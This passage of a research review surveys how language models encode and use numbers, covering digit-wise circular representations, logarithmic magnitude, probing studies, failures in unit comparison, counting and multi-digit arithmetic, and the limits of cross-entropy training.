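*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as though it had got one digit wrong and the rest right. A model relying on an approximate total would more often be off by a small amount. When Llama compared pairs of numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong for 8% of the pairs that differed in the hundreds and 6% of those that differed in the units, even though a difference in the hundreds is far larger.

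Levy and Geva then fitted a separate circular probe for each digit. The probes recovered every digit of an unseen number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single circular probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around after 9, and so change 375 into 325. Llama's answer was exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, but it came close about half the time. Levy and Geva accept that models may also represent numbers in other ways.

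Digit circles fit well with the helix. The units-digit circle is the period-10 circle. The tens-digit circle goes round once every 100 numbers, like the period-100 circle, but in ten steps.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used probes that predicted the base-2 logarithm of a number, as Yuchi and colleagues did. "Linearly" in the title means that the probe extracts the value as a weighted sum, so it doesn't imply that the numbers are evenly spaced. On numbers of 2 to 10 digits in Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the predictions followed the true values closely, but fewer than half came within 1% of them. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions depended mostly on the numeral's length, and by the middle layers they were much closer to the value.

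Zhu and colleagues also tested whether changing hidden states changes the answers. When they pushed the hidden states in six consecutive layers of Mistral 7B towards larger numbers, the model's answer to a sum increased in up to 73% of cases. Any increase counted as a success, whether or not it was the right size. In another test, on 5678 + 1234, they replaced the hidden state at the digit 7 with one from the numeral 9999. The model answered 6932, which is correct for 5698 + 1234, as if only that digit had changed. The result is better evidence for separate digits than for a single stored value, though it is less surprising because Mistral reads one digit per token.

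AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured how models space numbers internally. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, found the direction along which the hidden states varied most, and fitted a growth factor to the gaps between groups along that direction. The gaps would grow tenfold at each step on a linear scale (a factor of 10) and stay equal on a logarithmic one (a factor of 1). In six models the factor ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, close to logarithmic or even more compressed.

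The result depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the direction that best matched the known values, the factor ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction of greatest variation barely put the numbers in order. The length of the numerals could also explain some of the pattern more simply. The logarithm and the number of digits rise together around powers of ten, so a model that recorded only length would look logarithmic. In Pythia and Mistral, random strings of letters, matched in length to the numerals, lined up by length almost as well as the numbers did.

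Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to separate length from size. Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the starting magnitude:

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = k$$

If $k$ is 0.2, a person can just tell 10 from 12, or 100 from 120. Both pairs are equally far apart on a logarithmic scale because they have the same ratio. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences and measured the distance between the hidden states for every pair. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one at all 16 of the later layers. The logarithm of the number explained 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances, while the number of digits explained only 8% to 15%.

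The logarithmic and linear findings hardly conflict, because Zhu and colleagues had fitted the logarithm of the number. Cacioli gives another reason they are compatible, correctly noting that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so a linear probe can follow it.

The disagreement with Levy and Geva is harder to settle from Cacioli's data, because the analysis controlled for the number of digits in a numeral but not for which digits they were. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero. Numbers that end in zero all fall at the same point on each of the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so the study could hardly have detected those circles. Together, the experiments suggest that the same vectors contain both a rough, logarithmic measure of size, which separates 20 from 500, and a more exact code for digits, which separates 799 from 800.

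The compression may come from the training text. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web pages and found that small ones were much more common, with frequency falling roughly as $n^{-0.77}$. Because 3 appears far more often than 703, telling small numbers apart improves a model's predictions more than telling large ones apart. Cacioli did not train models on text with a different mix of numbers, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

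It is also unclear how much models use the logarithmic pattern. Cacioli moved Llama's hidden states along the direction that tracks size while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this had a small effect on the answers, but about four times as large as moving the states in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had almost no effect. Llama's choices were consistent with a threshold of about 20%, which is within the human range, though the uncertainty range was 4% to 36%. Mistral had the same kind of internal pattern, but its choices depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio.

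In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used probes built from sine waves to read numbers from 0 to 999 in ordinary sentences, such as those in recipes and medical notes. In six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, the probes recovered the exact number more than 90% of the time in most tests, including for numbers they had not been fitted on. Accuracy was lowest in the first and last layers. The claim that tokens carry no magnitude is therefore wrong for trained models, because their hidden states contain enough information to identify the number, though recovering it depends on probing for the right pattern.

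### Numbers that look alike as text

Size is only one of the things that make the vectors for two numbers similar. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of major providers' models (R² of at least 0.95). But the main directions of variation explained less than 40% of the differences between the vectors. Reconstruction got worse when the numbers had more decimal places or included both positive and negative values.

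Text-embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector so that search software can find similar passages. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that the similarity of these vectors correlates more with how similar the numerals are as text than with how close the numbers are in value. Recent large models had the same weakness, and it was among the most pronounced in Google's EmbeddingGemma, which has only 300 million parameters.

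Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found a similar mixture in the answers of chat models. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The first was a numerical distance based on logarithms, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The second was edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into the other. By edit distance, 800 is 1 away from 100 but 3 away from 799.

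Numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Both distances still contributed when the prompt's context changed, but their shares shifted. Edit distance alone explained 16% when the prompt marked the numbers as integers and 31% when it marked them as strings of text. With numbers written in base 4, which is rare in ordinary text, edit distance explained 37% of the variation in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings and numerical distance explained 34%. In base 10, edit distance explained 11% and numerical distance explained 78%, so the model's sense of size depends heavily on the familiar notation.

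The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B also mixed numerical distance with edit distance. Marjieh and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict the numerical distance between two numbers, and its output correlated with that distance at 0.92 but also with edit distance at 0.39.

People also show some digit effects. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites a 1981 experiment in which the time people needed to compare two-digit numbers jumped at the boundaries between decades. Still, people can ignore how a number is written when only its size matters, which some models often failed to do.

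Marjieh and colleagues tested whether models confuse a number's spelling with its size by asking them to choose between test tubes. In a typical prompt, the target concentration was 785 parts per million and the tubes held 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares two digits with the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the similar spelling in 37% of the three-digit problems and 47% of the five-digit ones. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11% and 19%, and GPT-4o in 0.02% and 0.41%. In every problem, the tube closer in size was not the one closer in spelling, which makes such errors more likely than in everyday use. The researchers also allowed only a bare number as the reply, so the models couldn't write out the two differences before choosing.

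## Why size held inside does not always reach the answer

When Llama 3.1 8B picked the wrong test tube, its hidden states still contained the sizes of the numbers. A size stored there helps the model answer correctly only if later layers use it to raise the score of the right token. In experiments on comparisons, units and counting, some models often failed at this step.

### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

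Yuchi and colleagues asked models to compare a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary digits, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got between 50% and 70% right, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a larger closed model, got 94.19%. When both numbers used the same notation, the models made no mistakes, though Levy and Geva had found some errors on pairs that differ in a single digit.

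The researchers fitted two kinds of linear probe to the small models' hidden states. The first predicted the magnitude of each number. In Mistral 7B, its median relative error was 2.3% on the test questions and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. For 580, an error of 2.3% means a prediction of 567 or 593, and an error of 19% means 487 or 691. Both errors are too large to tell 570 from 580. The 2.3% figure also depends on the narrow form of the questions. A probe fitted only on ordinary numerals explained 56% of the variation among numerals in scientific notation, and a probe fitted only on scientific notation explained 34% of the variation among ordinary numerals.

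The second kind of probe read the hidden state at the end of the question and predicted which number was larger. It was right more than 93% of the time in every model, so the hidden states contained the result of the comparison as well as the rough size of each number. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons.

| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
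|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

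The comparison between the first two columns is partly unfair, because the probe learned from 8,000 solved pairs while the model had a single example in its prompt. Llama 2 always chose the position that had held the right answer in the example, rather than comparing the numbers. When the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, its choices swapped too. All the models improved with up to five examples in the prompt. Even then, the small ones did no better than chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, where GPT-4.1 got 75% to 85% right.

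Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrow task, makes the comparison fairer. After fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs, the models' average rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. Most of the gap therefore probably arose because the models had never learned to use the information for this kind of question.

Yuchi and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a second penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

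$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual penalty on the written answer, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$, weighted by $\beta = 0.02$, is the penalty on a probe attached at 90% of the model's depth. Training with both penalties raised the average to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. The paper's abstract presents the extra 3.22 points as a gain over the base models, but its figures show a gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

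The added penalty also teaches the model which number is larger, so it may help simply by giving more training on the same task. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence than Yuchi and colleagues suggest that better internal representations cause better answers. They also tried a penalty that trained the hidden states to encode each number's magnitude more exactly, but it did not help. Magnitude was already easy to read from the hidden states on these questions, so there was little to gain.

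Some of the failures may occur because information about size appears too late in the model's layers. Models whose probes did better in the first three layers also wrote better answers. For scientific notation, the most accurate magnitude probes were near the last layers, which Yuchi and colleagues suspect is too late for the model to compare the numbers.

The test used only positive exponents and one question template, and the researchers could not probe GPT-4.1. It also left out units, so it did not cover comparisons such as 5 miles and 50 metres, where the smaller number is the longer distance.

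### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. They measured how close each comparison was by its quantity margin, the difference between the two quantities on a logarithmic scale:

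$$\mathrm{QM} = \log_{10} r_1 - \log_{10} r_2 + \log_{10} s_1 - \log_{10} s_2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two numbers, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units in a common unit such as metres. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04. The margin is negative because the second length is larger, and it is near zero because the two lengths are close.

The models answered well when the margin was large, but their accuracy fell sharply as the margin approached zero. They did worse when a question mixed metric and imperial units. Spelling out a unit, as in "centimetre" instead of "cm", tended to help a little.

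People normally compare two such lengths by converting both to one unit. To find out whether the models do something similar, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other and tried to predict that preference with a weighted sum of simple inputs. The table shows how much of the variation in this preference each set of inputs explained for Qwen3-4B on metric lengths. Near-ties are pairs with a margin of at most 0.2, which means the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

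| Inputs | All comparisons | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Which numeral is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The first row uses only two yes-or-no facts, one about which length has the larger numeral and one about which has the larger unit. It predicts the model's preference better than the true lengths do. In a near-tie between different metric units, the length with the larger numeral always has the smaller unit, so the two cues conflict. For example, 110 cm has the larger numeral, but 1.2 m has the larger unit. The model's answer then depends on how it weighs the two cues, which has little to do with which length is greater.

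The scores for near-ties exaggerate the contrast, because the margin hardly varies among them and so cannot explain much. The scores for all comparisons are a fairer test, and there the cues still score higher, at 0.817 against 0.690 for the margin.

Sasaki and colleagues also searched the models' hidden states for the parts that carry the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units, and replaced those parts with values from other questions. This changed the answers as predicted more often than replacing the parts that carry the two lengths on a common scale. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, the first point at which the model has read everything it needs. Replacing the common-scale lengths also worked more often than chance, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that a model may do some exact conversion as well as using cues.

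These results are for answers given immediately, without written reasoning. A version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly, sometimes in both directions.

### The right count inside a wrong answer

Counting allows a stricter test, because researchers can check whether the hidden state still held the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on counting the items in lists of 3 to 15 words. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 89%. When a model was wrong, a linear probe still recovered the true count from its hidden state in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for a probe fitted on shuffled labels.

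Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters always counted lists of ten common words correctly, but it was right only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. After writing the first 1, it assigned a probability of 0.885 to 2 as the next digit and 0.111 to 1. When Ait Hou and colleagues converted the hidden states of middle layers directly into token scores, they found the correct digit, which later layers overrode.

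Tokenization does not explain these errors. Lists of random letters and digits took about four times as many tokens per item, yet every model counted them more accurately than lists of common words. Qwen often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one, while Llama 3.1 70B nearly always answered too low. Reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward block corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. In Qwen, the change also introduced more errors than it corrected.

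A model can give a wrong answer about a long list because its internal count has degraded. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tracked this count in six open models, including on lists longer than each could reliably count. On those lists, the count in the earliest layer examined still rose with the true count, but at no more than half the rate for shorter lists. In the last layer of all six models, it fell as the true count rose.

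Similar results exist for arithmetic. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) fitted one probe to a model's answer and another to the correct answer, and flagged an error when the probes disagreed. In the later layers, detectors of this kind were 80% to 90% accurate at predicting whether the first digit of the model's answer was right.

A stronger test is to change the hidden state and see how the answer changes. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, did this with four small vision-language models, on pictures of one to nine objects. Probes for the true count reached their best accuracy in earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer, and the two kinds of probe relied on different directions in the hidden state. Pushing the hidden state towards the true count raised accuracy on all four sets of synthetic pictures, while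 pushing it in random directions lowered accuracy.

This shows that the direction affects the answer, but the push isn't a practical fix because the researchers had to know the right count to choose it. Another version works without the right count. It uses a probe to detect likely errors, then asks the model to try again, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points.

### Comparing quantities that a model cannot name

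Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a small vision-language model so that they could control which numbers appeared in its training. They trained it to count characters in text up to 99, but to count black stones in pictures of Go boards only up to 49. The boards also had white stones, so that the model could not rely on how full the board looked.

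The model counted perfectly within both ranges. On boards with 50 or more stones, its accuracy dropped abruptly to zero, though it had learned numerals up to 99 from text. Its wrong answers clustered at 49, the largest count it had learned from pictures, and at small numbers such as 5 and 6. Sometimes it gave no answer.

Pang and colleagues then gave the model a board and a list of characters and asked whether the two had the same number of items. They had again trained it only on boards with up to 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although it could not name any of those quantities. Its accuracy began to fall in the middle of that range.

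Their explanation is that the model learned separate number systems for pictures and text, with no general link between them. In 73.58% of the cases they examined, the attention heads essential for counting stones did not overlap with those essential for counting characters.

Their other evidence that the model "sees" the right quantity is less direct than it looks. A probe checked each position on the board for a black stone, and a program outside the model added up the results. The sum was correct even for 120 stones, which shows that the vision encoder distinguishes individual stones, but not that the model ever computes the total.

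The same applies to Pang and colleagues' test of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on boards with up to 20 stones. The model's accuracy fell steeply above five stones and approached zero by 15, while the summed probe readings stayed more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language model. They did not report the comparison task for Qwen3-VL, so the finding that a model can compare quantities it cannot name comes only from the small model. They conclude that more training data will not be enough to fix the problem, but they did not test this by training models on different amounts of data.

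### What the training penalty rewards

Training could in principle close these gaps by itself, since it adjusts every layer to make the right token more probable. The usual penalty, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gave to the correct token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(\text{correct token})$$

Suppose the correct token is 800 and two models both give it a probability of 0.4. One puts the remaining 0.6 on 799 and the other puts it on 3.

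| Where the other 0.6 goes | Cross-entropy | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 799 | 0.916 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.916 | 478 |

Both models get the same penalty, although the second model's answers are on average about 800 times further from the truth. Ignoring distance is useful for ordinary words. As *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) points out, tokens that are next to each other in a vocabulary can have unrelated meanings, so there is no reason to reward a model for picking a neighbour. For numbers, it means that tokens carry no magnitude in the training penalty, just as they carry none in the embedding table. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) is one of several attempts to address this by making the penalty depend on numerical distance.

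However, models train on many examples, and giving probability to values near the answer can lead to a lower average loss than giving it to distant ones. Suppose a model reads about many similar tanks, of which 40% hold 800 litres, 30% hold 799 and 30% hold 801. If the model gives exactly these probabilities, its average cross-entropy is 1.09. If it gives 0.4 to 800, 0.05 to each neighbour and 0.5 to 3, the average is 2.16. When the answer is 800, the loss is the same whether the model gives the remaining probability to 799 or to 3, but giving it to 799 reduces the loss on the tanks that hold 799 litres.

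Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probabilities. The logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, has this property. They also note that this score gives no credit for probability placed near the true value, and that sensitivity to distance can be desirable. With enough examples, a model trained on cross-entropy learns that 799 is a likely capacity when it is one, but it has to learn this from data about 799, because cross-entropy gives 799 no credit when the answer is 800.

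How much data this takes depends on how the model writes numbers. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, studied a small transformer that writes a number digit by digit and trains on plain cross-entropy. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with a smooth distribution $f$, written with $k$ binary digits and learned from $N$ examples, they derived the expected squared error of the learned distribution, leaving out negligible terms:

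$$\text{error} \approx \frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy + \frac{2^k}{N}$$

Each extra binary digit halves the width of the intervals the model can distinguish, which shrinks the first term. It also doubles the number of intervals whose probability the model has to learn, which increases the second. With 16,384 examples of one bell-shaped distribution, about five digits worked best.

The formula assumes that the model can fit any distribution, however jagged. With only 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the transformer did much better than the formula predicts, while a model that treated every interval as a separate category did about as badly as predicted. Song and Bahri suggest that the transformer tends towards smooth distributions, in which neighbouring numbers get similar probabilities. If so, some of the model's sense of which numbers are close together comes from how the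 network learns, even though the penalty doesn't reward it.

Their tests on real data also support the reply. On most prediction tasks with up to 10,000 training examples, the digit-writing transformer ranked outcomes better than a standard network that outputs one number directly. It also beat the version with a separate category for each interval on the vast majority of tasks. By the same reasoning, a language model that writes three-digit chunks probably needs more examples than one that writes single digits.

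*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) nevertheless calls the mismatch between cross-entropy and numerical prediction the critical barrier to this approach. The two positions partly concern different conditions. Song and Bahri's model trained on thousands of examples of the same task, wrote numbers one digit at a time, and could only produce valid numbers. Song and Bahri expect predictions to be worse in ordinary language models, whose vocabularies group digits together and whose sampling is looser.

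Most quantities also appear only once or a few times in a language model's training text. The model can learn that 799 is a plausible capacity for one tank only by generalising from other tanks. The structure that *Convergent Evolution* traced to the words and numbers around each numeral shows that some such generalisation happens. It works best for quantities that people write about often, which do not include the capacity of an unusual tank.

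A model with good probabilities can still give a poor estimate, depending on how the program running it chooses an answer. Song and Bahri note that the median of a distribution gives the smallest average absolute error, while its most probable value gives the most exact matches. A program that always takes the most probable token tends towards the most probable value. One that draws tokens at random will occasionally pick a wrong early token, and if that token sets the number's size, the answer can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

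## Calculating distance and volume from written numbers

When the text gives every length, finding a distance or a volume takes only arithmetic. The longest straight line inside a box runs from one corner to the opposite corner, and Pythagoras' theorem gives its length:

$$\sqrt{30^2 + 40^2 + 120^2} = \sqrt{900 + 1{,}600 + 14{,}400} = \sqrt{16{,}900} = 130\ \text{cm}$$

The volume is the product of the three lengths:

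$$30 \times 40 \times 120 = 144{,}000\ \text{cm}^3 = 144\ \text{litres}$$

The diagonal takes three squarings, two additions and a square root. The volume takes two multiplications and a division by 1,000. A model that answers at once has to do all of these calculations within its layers. It can write the leading 1 of 130 from a rough total of the squares, because the square root of any number from 10,000 to just under 40,000 starts with 1 and has three digits before the decimal point. The model needs the exact total for the later digits.

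The numbers in this example are convenient. All three lengths end in zero, and 3, 4, 12 and 13 appear in many geometry exercises, so a model may recall the answer instead of calculating it. A box of 37 × 48 × 123 cm needs the same operations with less convenient numbers. Its diagonal is about 137.1 cm and its volume is 218,448 cm³, or 218.4 litres. To find the volume, the model has to work out 37 × 48 = 1,776 and then 1,776 × 123.

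### Why multiplication is hard in one pass

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out what each digit of a product depends on. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units at $i = 0$, with zeros in any places that a number doesn't fill. The total $t_k$ of column $k$ is the carry from the column before plus the digit products that belong there, and the last digit of that total is the digit $c_k$ of the product:

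$$t_k = \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\, b_{k-i}, \qquad t_{-1} = 0, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10$$

For 37 × 48, the units column is 7 × 8 = 56, which gives the digit 6 and a carry of 5. The tens column is 7 × 4 + 3 × 8 + 5 = 57, which gives the digit 7 and another carry of 5. The last column is 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, so the product is 1,776. Its hundreds digit depends on all four input digits. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on 10 of the 16 digit products, and the digits to its left depend on even more. When two numbers are added, each column depends only on its own digits and one carry.

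Language models also write a number's leading digits first, before working out the columns that carry into them. Bai and colleagues removed this difficulty by writing every number in reverse, units first. Even so, a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer, trained on questions and answers alone, solved fewer than 1% of products of two four-digit numbers. A version with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. The models quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit.

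The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy when the researchers trained it with implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first include the worked steps between question and answer. The researchers then remove some of the steps after each round of training, until only the question and answer remain. The finished model answers without writing any steps, so even a very small transformer can multiply four-digit numbers in its layers, though ordinary training had not taught it to do so.

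Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful model worked. Attention heads in the first layer each combined one pair of digits and stored the result at an earlier position in the text. Heads in the second layer collected the stored results required for each output digit. A linear probe recovered the column total $t_k$ much more accurately from this model than from the failed one. When the researchers added a penalty for mispredicting that total to the ordinary training, the model learned the task without worked steps. This remedy works only if someone already knows which intermediate quantity the model must compute. Some larger models can learn the task without it, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% after fine-tuning.

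In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) replies that the dependence on distant digits comes from writing the numbers in a line. Someone multiplying on paper deals only with neighbouring digits and a carry at each step. Wei reproduced this with binary numbers by putting each digit product in its own cell of a grid. At every step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries to the next cell, so each cell uses information only from its immediate neighbours.

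A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and made no errors on test numbers of up to 4,096 digits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on numbers longer than those they were trained on.

Wei's result is good evidence that multiplication is hard because of how a model receives the numbers and how many steps it can take. The result is less helpful for language models. Wei's grid already contains all the digit products, so the network only has to add and carry. Even so, it needed 4,106 steps for the longest numbers, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token. The tests in the two papers also differ, since Bai and colleagues used numbers of the same length in training and testing. Bai and colleagues agree with Wei that intermediate steps help, though Wei considers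 a written chain of steps only a partial remedy.

### Right size, wrong digits

When estimating a volume, the size of the error matters more than whether every digit is right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The models had to complete prompts such as "37 × 48 =" with no working. The table gives the share of correct answers and how often a wrong tens digit and the right one were both odd or both even, which would happen about 45% of the time by chance.

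| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits that were correctly odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Qwen3.5-2B solved 66.6% of the problems with at most two digits in each number, but only 26.5% of those with three digits in each. The last step in calculating the volume of the 37 × 48 × 123 box is multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, and Gemma solved 0.8% of problems of that kind.

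When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, though, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average, or about 2.4 litres for a box of 218 litres. An estimate that close would get a perfect MRA but fail a test of exact arithmetic. Bolton and colleagues link the result to Zhou and colleagues' finding that models represent a number's approximate size separately from its exact digits. The tens digits fit this account too, since a model that often gets a digit wrong but keeps it correctly odd or even has probably retained the wave of period 2 and lost some of the finer information. However, the effect was absent in Gemma and Llama, and the researchers did not look inside any of the models.

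Errors in addition follow a different pattern. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and its wrong digits were mostly off by one. They explain this with a quantity called the carry potential, $\Phi$, which measures how much the columns to the right contribute to the current one. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model holds a slightly inaccurate version of $\Phi$ and rounds that down instead:

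$$\hat{c} = \lfloor \Phi + \varepsilon \rfloor, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the carry the model uses and $\varepsilon$ is a random error. With $\sigma$ at about 0.05, the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. It predicts a wrong carry about 16% of the time when $\Phi$ is 0.95, and almost never when $\Phi$ is 1.5. It would also explain why the carrying errors that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models cluster in columns that add up to 9 or 10.

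As with counting, a model that wrote the wrong digit often still contained the right information. Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the last layer, and replaced any digit that was inconsistent with them. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a variant of the test, supplying the true column sums raised the share only to 90.5%, while supplying the true carries raised it to 96.0%, so the carry was the main weakness.

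The same formula does not work for multiplication. Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers, and it predicted them worse than a constant error rate would. One likely reason is that the carry potential can reach 17 in 99 × 99, but always stays below 3 when adding three numbers. Most of the wrong digits were off by one only in the highest columns of the longest products.

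### What written steps and calculators cost

Writing out the steps removes most of these errors. For the 30 × 40 × 120 box, the working takes about a hundred tokens, even if every character is its own token. Longer numbers take far more tokens. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on nine tasks using numbers with up to 15 significant digits.

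Nearly all the models were perfect at sorting numbers and finding the largest or smallest, and all did very well on addition and averages. Models that reasoned at length did better than the others on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations. Scores on these tasks were roughly the share of the 15 digits a model got right before its first mistake. No model that answered without lengthy reasoning scored above 60% on any of them. The models that did well used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that some closed models used a calculator without showing it, so the scores may overstate what those models can do unaided.

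Few questions about boxes or rooms involve 15-digit numbers, so token use is a problem mainly for scientific and engineering work. At 10,000 tokens per multiplication, a problem with a hundred multiplications would take a million tokens. To address this, Kreitner and colleagues encode each number as a single token.

Using a calculator takes less computation. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a short program to add the numbers. It was the only system whose accuracy did not drop sharply as the numbers approached 100 digits. Its remaining errors came from not running the program or from miscopying the result. Kreitner and colleagues object that a model with a calculator must wait for each answer and can't use the result within the same pass.

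### Positions on grids and in coordinates

Text often gives positions, from which the model must calculate distances. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put an X and the letters A to G on square grids of dots, from 10 × 10 to 200 × 200, and asked models which letter was nearest to the X and which was farthest away. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking).

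| Model | Five smallest grids | Five largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 100% | 16% |

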